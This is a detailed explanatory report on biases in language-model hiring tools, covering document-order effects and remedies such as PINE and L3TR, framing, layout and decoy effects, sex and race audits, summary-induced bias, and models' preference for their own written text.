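Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, makes a model's output independent of the order of the documents. It requires no further training and changes two things in every layer:

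- **The mask.** Each document can draw on all the others, whether they come before or after it. Within a document, tokens still draw only on earlier ones, so the word order keeps its meaning.
- **The positions.** The method measures how relevant the documents are to one another without using their positions. It then treats the more relevant ones as closer, wherever they stand in the prompt.

Neither step uses the original order of the documents, and Wang and colleagues prove that the output cannot depend on it. They compared PINE with running the models normally on the two answers in random order. On the reasoning problems, PINE raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 78.9% to 87.6%. Over the whole benchmark, which also covers chat and safety, accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 77.4%, and one of the nine models tested became slightly less accurate. Llama-3-8B reached 66.7% with PINE, so it still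 chose the worse answer about a third of the time, regardless of the order.

PINE took about twice as long as ordinary use to process pairs and eight times as long for 20 documents. It also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial services. Less thorough changes may leave some bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed internal signals of position from reward models, which score other models' answers, and this reduced position bias in many cases without eliminating it.

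Du and Liu designed their method, L3TR, for lists of résumés, and it requires training. Ten special tokens at the start of each résumé can draw on the other résumés, which most tokens cannot do, and the model uses these ten to compare applicants. L3TR also numbers the tokens of every résumé as if it came directly after the job description, so the last résumé is no further from the description than the first. During training, the letters that label the résumés change at random, which discourages the model from favouring particular letters.

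The test used data from a recruitment platform with about 29,000 résumés and 1,200 jobs. Du and Liu put the approved résumé in each of the 15 places, with the labels shuffled, and scored the model 1 if it ranked that résumé first, ½ if second, and so on. The average score differed between the best and worst places by 0.208 with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.014 with L3TR.

L3TR also improved accuracy, with the model ranking the approved résumé first in 79.5% of lists, up from 70.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. But the other 14 résumés in each list were chosen at random, and many were probably poor matches for the job, so the result does not show how well L3TR would distinguish between several good finalists.

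Du and Liu also tried using the bias instead of removing it. They first sorted the résumés with simple software by similarity to the job description, so that likely matches came early. With a small model without fine-tuning, the share of lists with the approved résumé on top rose from 7.9% to 22.8%. But a good applicant whose wording differs from the job description would start further down the list, and the order effect would add to that disadvantage.

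### What the remedies cost

Scoring each applicant alone avoids order effects and is cheap. The table shows the cost of screening 100 applicants, excluding the instructions and the model's answers. It uses the average lengths in Du and Liu's hiring data, which are 1,214 tokens for a résumé and 352 for a job description.

| Method | Requests | Tokens read | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list, one order | 1 | 0.12 million | Remains |
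| Each applicant alone | 100 | 0.16 million | Cannot occur |
| One list, 100 rotations | 100 | 12.2 million | Averaged over all places |
| Every pair, random order | 4,950 | 13.8 million | Falls at random |
| Every pair, both orders | 9,900 | 27.5 million | Detected, but leaves ties |

For 100 applicants, comparing every pair in both orders takes 99 times as many requests as scoring each applicant alone, and about 176 times as much text. PINE would need only one comparison per pair, or 4,950 in total, but each takes about twice as long, so the total time would be similar.

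Scoring résumés one at a time can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the model. In Du and Liu's test, the large commercial model GLM-4-Plus ranked the approved résumé first in 68.2% of cases when it received all 15 together, and in 62.4% when it scored them separately. For the small model ChatGLM3-6B, the figures were 7.9% and 32.7%. Random guessing would have succeeded in 6.7% of cases, so the small model did barely better than chance when given the whole list.

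An employer could also combine the two approaches by scoring all 100 applicants alone and then comparing each pair of the top ten in both orders. That would take 190 requests, and order could affect only the final comparisons. However, a strong applicant wrongly ranked eleventh in the first round would be left out of those comparisons.

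## Do the wording of the task and the layout of a résumé change the decision?

Scoring applicants one at a time removes the effect of order, but a score can still depend on how the employer words the request or how a résumé presents its facts. A change in the decision for either reason is called a framing effect. Simple rewordings of the request have had little effect on recent large models. Changing how a résumé presents the same facts has altered many decisions, but the most direct test covered only small models.

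### Choosing a winner or a loser

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models which of two people to promote and, separately, which of two to lay off. A model that consistently rated one group more highly would choose that group for promotions and the other for layoffs. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the study.

In twelve scenarios the chosen person would get something good, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and in twelve others something bad, such as a layoff, an eviction or deportation. Language models wrote 50 documents for each scenario, including application letters, op-eds and managers' reports, and each document stated a person's name and sex. The tested models judged 50 pairs per scenario, then judged each pair again with the names and sexes swapped.

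The models chose women in 56.4% of about 24,000 favourable decisions (Cohen's *h* = 0.26). When the outcome was unfavourable, they chose men in 51.3% of decisions (*h* = 0.05), and almost no individual model showed a significant preference. That figure would have been about 56% if the models had rated women higher by the same margin everywhere. The first-listed person won 57.2% of the favourable decisions, but Rozado found a much weaker order effect, or none, when the outcome was unfavourable.

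This comparison does not isolate the wording, because the two sets of scenarios used different tasks and different documents. Perhaps the people in the unfavourable scenarios differed more clearly from each other, so sex and order had less influence. The task mattered even among the favourable scenarios, where the preference for women was significant in all but the two medical ones. Only a few of the 24 scenarios concerned work. A better test would give a model the same two personnel files and ask once whom to promote and once whom to lay off.

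### Rewording the request

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024), five models, all now old, wrote emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. Each prompt gave the applicant's first name and let the model decide the outcome. The 820 prompts combined five phrasings of the request, four levels of qualification and 41 roles, one of them unspecified. The models wrote over two million emails. Depending on the model, acceptance rates for the most and least favoured groups of names differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

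Some prompts produced larger gaps than those averages. The table shows how often Mistral-7B accepted applicants with names typical of white women and white men.

| Applicant's qualifications in the prompt | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| "Highly qualified" | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| "Somewhat qualified" | 42.9% | 52.8% |
| "Not qualified" | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The gap between the sexes was almost zero with the first prompt and ten points with the third, so an auditor who used only one prompt would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it was. A name can change few decisions when a model accepts or rejects nearly everyone, but that does not explain the small gap in the first row. A statement about qualifications changes the facts of the case as well as the wording. The main results of An and colleagues combine the five phrasings, so they do not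 show how much a paraphrase alone changed the outcome.

In *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, Burema, Schuth and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on hiring decisions in Dutch. All four were sensitive to how the researchers wrote the prompts. *Dutch LLM Overview*, a comparison of models for government use, gives an example question from the benchmark, in which a person of a stated nationality "with extensive experience" interviews for a job as a data scientist. The wording may matter more here than it would with a full résumé, because the question includes so little information about the applicant.

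Newer models have been less sensitive to wording. Vohra and Ravikiran tested two rewordings of their rating instructions on five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The average rating of job applications was 3.18 out of 5 with the original wording and 3.21 and 3.26 with the new ones.

Both rewordings seemed to turn the models against Black applicants, but the test had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. With the first rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43, compared with original averages of 3.20 and 3.15. When Vohra and Ravikiran retested that rewording with each group's names spread equally over the applications, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

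Castleman and colleagues also got similar results from three versions of their prompts, across nine models including GPT-5. Both studies reworded the request without changing what it asked for, so different instructions could still have larger effects.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes work by Sivakaminathan and Musi on how the language of the job advertisement, which is also part of the prompt, affects ChatGPT's screening. Advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT's assessments of candidates repeated that emphasis.

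### Adding a weaker candidate

The other candidates in the prompt can also change how a model sees a choice. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to fill posts for which two qualifications were equally important. These were the candidates for a nursing job:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
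|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

Candidates A and B are equally strong overall. Candidate C is worse than A on both criteria but has more experience of patient care than B. The models chose A more often when C was on the list, although no one should hire C and adding C should not make A more attractive. Consumer researchers, who first documented this attraction effect in people, call an option like C a decoy.

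Valkanova and Yordanov averaged their results over every order of the candidates, so position cannot explain the decoy effect. The effect appeared in all six jobs they tested, although GPT-4 showed it for mechanical engineers only after they gave the decoy the same degree as the candidate it resembled.

A detailed warning about decoys, with an example, did not significantly reduce the average effect in either model. With GPT-4, the warning weakened or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly strengthened it for other jobs. Changing the description of the recruiter's role made no significant difference either.

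An old CV left in an employer's database could act as a decoy, making the same applicant's current one look better. An applicant could also create a decoy deliberately by submitting a weaker CV under another name. However, both models are old. Real résumés also contain far more than two qualifications, so one candidate is rarely so plainly inferior to another. Scoring applicants separately avoids the problem.

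### The same facts in another form

Chen and Xiao tested whether the form of a résumé affects a model's decision when the qualifications stay the same. Their study, from September 2026, covers 17 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs. For each occupation, they invented two qualified applicants, two borderline ones and two underqualified ones, which made 102 profiles. They then produced each résumé in five forms:

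- the original, with bullet points
- a wordier version that repeated the same facts
- paragraphs in place of bullet points
- prose polished by AI
- text with the errors and jumbled order that can result when software extracts it from a file.

An automatic check rejected any version of a résumé that lost a required fact or gained a relevant skill. It rejected five of the 510 résumés. The models scored each résumé separately. Both applicants in a pair always had résumés in the same form, and Chen and Xiao counted a flip whenever the result differed from that for the original résumés.

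| Model | Stronger applicant scored higher | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |

Chen and Xiao report how often changes in a résumé's form changed Qwen2.5-7B's decisions. Extraction errors changed 47.2% of decisions, AI polish 40.4%, paragraph formatting 38.0% and extra words 25.2%. The figure for AI polish may partly reflect a preference for AI-written text. The order may differ in other models, and Qwen was not clearly better than simple keyword matching at identifying the stronger applicant.

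These percentages measure how often the decision changed, not how often it was wrong. Suppose a model scores the stronger applicant higher in 78 of 100 pairs when the résumés have bullet points, and in 78 of the same pairs when they have paragraphs. The change in layout may still have changed 30 decisions, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, so the mistakes would affect different applicants.

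Some flips were not mistakes, because the applicants were equally qualified in three of the 15 possible pairs for each occupation. The study does not report scoring identical résumés more than once, so it is unclear how many flips came from randomness rather than from the new form.

The technical format of the request also mattered. Developers train chat models on text with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Llama-3.1-8B scored the stronger applicant higher in 78.1% of pairs with these markers and 62.2% without them. For Gemma-2-2B, adding the markers raised that share from 28.7% to 57.6%, but also raised the flip rate from 36.3% to 45.6%. Commercial chat services normally add the markers themselves, so this mainly concerns employers who run open models on their own computers.

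All six models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable. Castleman and colleagues created pairs of equally qualified applicants by rewording one résumé and giving the two applicants different identity cues. For software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in 99% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95%, but the smaller Gemma 3 12B did so in only 37%. New wording therefore rarely led the larger models to prefer one applicant. The test did not change the layout, and a model that declines to choose might still score the two résumés slightly differently.

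### When one model summarises and another decides

Some employers have a language model summarise résumés before anyone judges them, so anyone who reads only the summary relies on the model's description of the applicant. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) studied a process in which software finds résumés that match a job and a language model then summarises them. The researchers based this design on interviews with several corporations that use language models in hiring.

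In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined nearly a million such summaries by four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 9B. They gave each invented résumé eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth on how the applicant's experience suited the job. The researchers told the models to refer to the applicant neutrally, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name. A second model reading these summaries would seldom see the name, but the name could still influence that model through the first model's choice of words.

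Changing the name left the facts largely the same but sometimes changed the final sentence. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama 3.1 8B wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another. The first phrase describes a capacity, while the second sounds more like something the applicant has done. A program that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

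To see whether such differences affected decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two models rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models rated 5,000 sets, each with eight versions of the same applicant that differed only in the name. They saw the résumé, the final sentence of Gemma's summary or the whole summary. The last column below shows how often the ratings for two names given to the same applicant fell on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6.

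| Judge | What it read | Sets with scores at least 2 points apart | Pairs of names with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Final sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Final sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The ratings were much less stable when the judge read only the final sentence. They were about as stable with the whole summary as with the résumé, so the three factual sentences seem to have offset most of the final sentence's effect. The factual sentences offset less of it in the tenth of sets where the final sentence varied most in how far it presented the applicant as taking charge. Of those sets, 15.2% had scores at least two points apart when the judge read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the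 résumé.

An audit of average scores could miss these changes. When GPT-4o-mini read only the final sentence, the average scores of the eight groups did not differ significantly, because gains and losses cancelled out. Suppose changing the name on 100 résumés raises five scores by two points, lowers five others by two points and leaves 90 unchanged. The average change is zero, but ten applicants have different scores, and those near the cut-off may get a different decision. To find these changes, an auditor has to compare the versions of each résumé before averaging.

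Changing the name mostly affected summaries that were already unstable, so the name was often not the main cause of the instability. Nghiem and colleagues also had the models summarise every résumé twice under the same name, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random choices. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the final sentence unusually strongly, a new seed alone did too. The overlap would have been about 20% if the two effects were unrelated. Large changes were more common for résumés with more past jobs and usually less common for those that matched the job well.

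Summarising each résumé twice under the same name would therefore flag roughly three quarters of the cases most sensitive to names, without anyone needing to know the applicant's race or sex. It would not show which summary was fairer. The judges in this experiment were models, and a recruiter who also had the résumé might pay less attention to the summary's final sentence.

### When presentation is fair evidence

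Castleman and colleagues define a valid screener as one that responds to attributes relevant to the job and ignores all others. Whether it should respond to presentation therefore depends on the job. Clear, well-organised prose is relevant when an employer is hiring an editor, but hardly so for a welder. Even for an editor, a well-written résumé is weak evidence of the applicant's skill, because a friend, a paid adviser or a chatbot may have written it. A supervised writing test would be more informative. When reviewing a paper, a reviewer can justifiably give clearer prose a higher mark for clarity, but not for soundness.

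The ranking flips that Chen and Xiao found are hard to explain as a preference for good writing. Both résumés in a pair had the same form, so a model that rewarded polish should have raised both scores and mostly kept the ranking. Extraction errors come from the software that converts the file, so they are not evidence about the applicant for any job. If jumbled text makes a qualification hard to find, the model may miss it, and the applicant will not know why.

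The tone of an AI-written summary is not evidence of the applicant's writing ability, because the applicant did not write it. An employer who wants a model to judge an applicant's writing has to give the model text the applicant wrote.

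## Do models favour applicants by sex or race?

Most recent audits find that models treat men and women slightly differently, but which sex benefits varies between audits. Models have chosen women more often when comparing CVs, but have suggested higher salaries for men than for women with the same work history. In some studies, the favoured sex depends on the occupation. Results on race vary even more from model to model.

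### Choosing between a man and a woman

In Rozado's pairwise comparisons, the 22 models chose the woman 56.9% of the time overall, and each model favoured women by a statistically significant margin. They chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not significant. Neither larger models nor models that reason at length before answering were less biased than the others.

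Adding a line stating the applicant's sex raised women's share of the choices to 58.9%. Adding pronouns after a name helped both men and women, and applicants with pronouns were chosen over those without in 53.0% of comparisons.

In contrast, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found that most of the models they tested tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. For each of 332,044 real job advertisements, they asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. The advertisements came from an Indian government job portal, and the models included Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, according to eWeek. The two studies differ in their models, their country and how much they told the models about each applicant, so the difference in results has no single obvious cause.

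### Yes-or-no decisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed models one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to invite that person to a telephone interview. The applications were for about 6,000 real entry-level posts in the United States. The applicants in each matched pair had the same education, work history and age, but different names. Fourteen models judged 24,024 pairs that differed in race, and 13 of them also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in sex, all at a temperature of zero.

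The table shows eight of the models. A positive number means white applicants, or men, received more invitations, and a negative number means Black applicants, or women, did. The last column is the flip rate, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) | Pairs where the answer changed with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
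| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured white applicants or men. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black applicants, and seven still did after a correction for the number of tests. Ten of the 12 later models tested on sex favoured women.

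Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, followed in OpenAI's case by a move towards neutrality. The claim of a reversal depends on a single old model. An earlier audit they cite, by Veldanda and colleagues (2023), detected no bias by race or sex in a small number of models, although its résumés were less closely matched. The move towards neutrality is not general, since GLM-5.1, the newest of the 14 models, gave Black applicants the second-largest advantage in the study.

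GPT-5.4-mini favoured Black and white applicants about equally often, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of pairs. Some of these differences may be responses to particular names rather than to race. Others may be random, since a model can answer identical prompts differently even at a temperature of zero.

### Higher salaries for men

Keita and colleagues asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) for a salary estimate instead of a decision. Each model read the twelve versions of each résumé, which differed only in identity cues, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version than for the female version, by $756 to $2,715 a year (0.98% to 2.82% of the female average).

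When models were instructed to judge by the name alone but still received the whole résumé, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations. For DeepSeek in the recruiter's role, the gap rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Keita and colleagues treat this as a stress test because the instruction may itself encourage a model to rely on the name.

The identity cues included descriptive words as well as names, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". To separate the effects, the researchers combined each set of descriptions with both male and female names, titles and pronouns in 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate in the recruiter's role.

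| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The descriptions raised the estimates in all four models, whether the models played the recruiter or the senior expert. The name, title and pronouns raised them in three models when they played the recruiter, but only in Llama when they played the expert. Much of the salary gap therefore comes from how the applicants were described. Some of that wording could be relevant to pay, since an employer might reasonably take "business leader" as a sign of seniority. But if people tend to describe women in the words that led to lower estimates, women's real résumés will put them at the same disadvantage.

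The same models' other answers differed less between men and women. When suggesting suitable jobs, the models gave men only slightly more management titles than women. Their written recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive, but these differences largely followed the words the researchers had put into the résumés.

### Men's occupations and women's occupations

In November 2026, the journal *PNAS* published *Automating inequality?*, an experiment in which models both wrote and judged résumés. Elass (2024) had registered the plan two years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. It had three conditions, in which the model was given a female jobseeker, a male jobseeker, or one whose sex was not indicated. The study covered 98 occupations and produced 35,280 résumés, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*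 (2026). That is 60 for each model in each occupation.

*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) reports results for six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The models scored women about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Across all 98 occupations, the difference almost disappeared.

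Part of the gap came from the résumés the models had written. Those for women more often stressed friendliness and a willingness to take on extra tasks for colleagues. The rest came from the judging, because the models could score the same résumé differently when only the stated sex changed. A woman who used such a model to write her résumé could therefore lose marks both for its wording and for her sex.

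The salary results were less balanced. When the prompt stated the applicant's sex, the models recommended on average 1.6% less for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide. When a name indicated the applicant's sex instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes a study of 86,000 answers by researchers at Harvard and MIT, which also found that salary advice to the same candidate varied with sex.

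In a Mexican study, the favoured sex also depended on the occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 CVs and changed only the name and stated sex. Women's CVs for jobs such as truck driver scored higher with a man's name, while men's CVs for nursing and primary teaching scored higher with a woman's. The models that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested likewise recommended women less often for male-dominated occupations and more often for those associated with women.

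Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that earlier studies contradict each other because bias varies by occupation. A model that marks women down by 3% in half of occupations and up by 3% in the other half looks fair on average even though it is biased in every occupation. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that racial gaps in hiring software already in use can also disappear when an auditor combines all positions.

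This explanation is incomplete, because Rozado's models favoured women in every profession. They favoured women more in professions where women hold more of the jobs. The correlation between women's share of the jobs and their share of the models' choices was 0.48, which accounts for about 23% of the variation between professions. The models may favour women in general and also favour whichever sex usually does the job.

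### Why the results on race are harder to read

Race affected the salary estimates much less consistently than sex did. Keita and colleagues compared every pair of their six groups, separately for men and women, which gave 30 comparisons per model. In the recruiter's role, Llama showed no significant differences, Mistral five, DeepSeek 16, GPT-4o-mini 17 and GPT-3.5 19. On average across the models, Asian applicants ranked highest, and white and Native American applicants lowest.

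That ranking may have little to do with race. When the researchers asked four models to identify the applicants' groups, they recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They recognised the two lowest-ranked groups much less often, the Native American versions in 48% of answers and the white versions in only 8%. In most of the other answers, the models replied that they could not tell. Each group's résumés also listed different memberships and activities, some of which an employer might value for their own sake.

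Other audits have found disadvantages for Black applicants. *FAIRE* (2025), which tested five models, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were biased against Asian and Black applicants in particular. But in Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant gap between Black and white applicants.

Race and sex can also interact. In an audit by An and colleagues (2025), cited by Keita and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. If Black women gain as much as Black men lose, an auditor who looks at race alone will find no racial gap. The same research covered five models in all, and VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) concludes from it that employers should check combinations of race and sex.

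The best-known finding of discrimination against Black men comes from an older kind of system. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. According to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, these models preferred names common among Black people less than 10% of the time. They preferred women's names in 11.1% of cases and never preferred Black men's names to white men's. Chat models read instructions and weigh an applicant's merits, which embedding models don't do, so the result is weak evidence of how current chat models judge résumés. The result still matters to employers whose software uses embeddings to choose which résumés a chat model or recruiter sees.

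### From scores to choices

Some of the disagreement between the studies looks larger than it is because they measure bias in different units. A difference between two groups' average scores implies that one group will win a certain share of direct comparisons, so readers can check one measure against the other.

If men's and women's scores follow bell-shaped normal distributions with the same spread, and the women's average is *d* standard deviations higher, a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man with probability Φ(*d*/√2). Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, and the √2 accounts for the difference between two independent scores varying more than either score does. The models Rozado tested rated women higher by *d* = 0.09 when scoring CVs in isolation, so women would be expected to win 52.5% of pairs.

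But Rozado may have calculated *d* differently. The study reports a paired *t*-statistic of 16.14, and its design would produce 30,800 pairs of ratings. Dividing 16.14 by the square root of 30,800 gives 0.092, which suggests that the 0.09 is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. In that case, the predicted share is Φ(*d*), or 53.6%. Both predictions are well below the 56.9% that Rozado observed.

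Direct comparison therefore seems to enlarge the gap, as Rozado argues, perhaps because it makes the contrast between a man and a woman more prominent. But the preference could also be the same in both tests, with ties and random variation obscuring it in the separate ratings. An unchanged preference would be enough to produce the 56.9% if the differences between candidates varied about half as much in direct comparisons as in the separate ratings. The approximation is also rough, because whole-number ratings do not form a smooth bell curve.

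A cut-off can also turn a slight difference in scores into a more noticeable difference in outcomes. In the PNAS study's simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. If half of all applicants pass, a score difference of 0.12 standard deviations would produce a gap of that size, with 52.4% of men and 47.6% of women passing. If only about a tenth pass, the same score difference would let through 11.1% of men and 9.0% of women. The gap in percentage points is smaller, but women are 19% less likely than men to pass, compared with 9% when half of applicants pass.

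### One model, several verdicts

GPT-4o-mini appears in three of the audits, and its results show how much depends on the design.

| Audit | Question to the model | What differed between the applicants | Result for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Which of two people is better? | First name | Significantly favoured women |
| Gao and colleagues | Interview this person? | Name | Women ahead by 1.85 points |
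| Keita and colleagues, main study | What salary? | Name, title, pronouns and descriptions | Men ahead by 1.0% to 1.2% |
| Keita and colleagues, follow-up | What salary? | Name, title and pronouns | No significant difference |

The last result shows that GPT-4o-mini's salary gap in favour of men came from the descriptions, which the other two audits did not vary. With the descriptions held constant, its estimates were slightly higher for women, by 0.4% in the recruiter's role and 0.2% in the expert's, though neither difference was significant. This removes most of the apparent contradiction among the first three results, in which the model appears to prefer hiring women but paying men more.

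Male names, titles and pronouns raised DeepSeek's salary estimates even when the descriptions were the same, while DeepSeek-V3.1 invited women to interview more often than men. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, or the model may treat salary estimates and interview decisions differently. Its training text probably contains many reports that men earn more, and its salary estimates may reflect that pay gap without the model rating men as better applicants. Under either explanation, an applicant who relies on a lower estimate when negotiating could lose money.

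Bias can also depend on how much detail the prompt contains. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which adding realistic details about the hiring process led to gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. A short test prompt may therefore miss a bias that appears with an employer's longer one.

### Stereotypes and over-correction

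Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, in which most engineers are men and most nurses are women. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to make it more helpful and less offensive. Researchers suspect that the first stage teaches models occupational stereotypes and that the second sometimes overcorrects for them.

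The evidence for stereotypes is fairly good. Four studies, using different models and résumés from different countries, found that models favoured women more, or penalised them less, in occupations where women are common. In the PNAS study, models added stereotypical qualities, unprompted, to the résumés they wrote. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a separate program could still identify from the wording whether a résumé was for a man or a woman 81% of the time. These results do not show when the models learned the stereotypes, because the people who rate answers in the second stage of training may hold them too.

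Over-correction could explain why many models released since 2024 favour women and Black applicants, whereas simply copying past discrimination would not. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of ten models scored men lower in at least one industry, and called the problem "overdebiasing". *How to detect bias in large language models*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, reports that models also rated women and people of colour above white men in the audit of Texas teaching applications, and suggests over-correction as a possible reason.

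The evidence for this cause is so far indirect. Gao and colleagues point out that models which favour Black applicants also tend to favour women, as they would if the same training had shifted both preferences. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the race and sex gaps is about 0.3, but it falls to about zero without GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also trained on human feedback, so comparing it with later models is not a comparison between models with and without that training.

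Valerio Capraro of the University of Milan-Bicocca suspected that human feedback makes models especially likely to include women in traditionally male fields, according to PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*. Capraro's team tested several versions of ChatGPT, but these differ in much more than their feedback training. A more direct test would give the same matched résumés to an open model before and after the second stage of training. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Rozado did this, and Rozado leaves the cause open.

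The two explanations are compatible. If the first stage leads a model to associate some jobs with women and others with men, and the second adds a general preference for women, women will do better in every job, and best in the jobs they already dominate. Rozado's 22 models showed this pattern. In the six newer models of the PNAS study, the occupational stereotypes remained, but the scores showed almost no general preference for women.

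## Do models favour text written by themselves or by other models?

Many applicants now have a language model write or polish their applications, and an employer may use the same model to screen them. In most tests, language models have preferred model-written text to human-written text. It is less clear how often they also favour their own text over another model's, a bias researchers call self-preference. The largest effects appeared in tests where a model compared two short passages and saw nothing else about the applicant.

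### The applicant's summary or the model's

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 real résumés that job seekers had written before language models were common. Nine models, all now old, each wrote a new version of the short summary at the top of every résumé, based on the rest of the document. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's, without seeing the rest of the résumé. The two summaries appeared in random order, and the model had to answer "A" or "B".

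Xu and colleagues measure bias as the share of choices that went to the model's own text minus the share that went to the applicant's. A model that picks its own text with probability *p* has a bias of 2*p* − 1, so a model with no preference scores zero. Eight of the nine models favoured their own text, with biases between 26% and 98%.

Some of that bias could reflect better writing. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that controls for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé. If *β* is the regression's coefficient for the model's own text, the remaining bias is

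*e*^*β*/(1 + *e*^*β*) − 1/(1 + *e*^*β*).

For GPT-4o, *β* is 2.305 and *e*^*β* is about 10. If two summaries score the same on the controls, GPT-4o would pick its own about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%, a bias of 82%. The six larger models had biases of 67% to 82%.

The model's own text received 83% to 91% of choices, and the earlier figures are easy to misread as this share. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), for example, calls the earlier figures "self-preference rates". The figures here come from the 2026 version of the study. Xu and colleagues' October 2025 abstract gives 68% to 92%.

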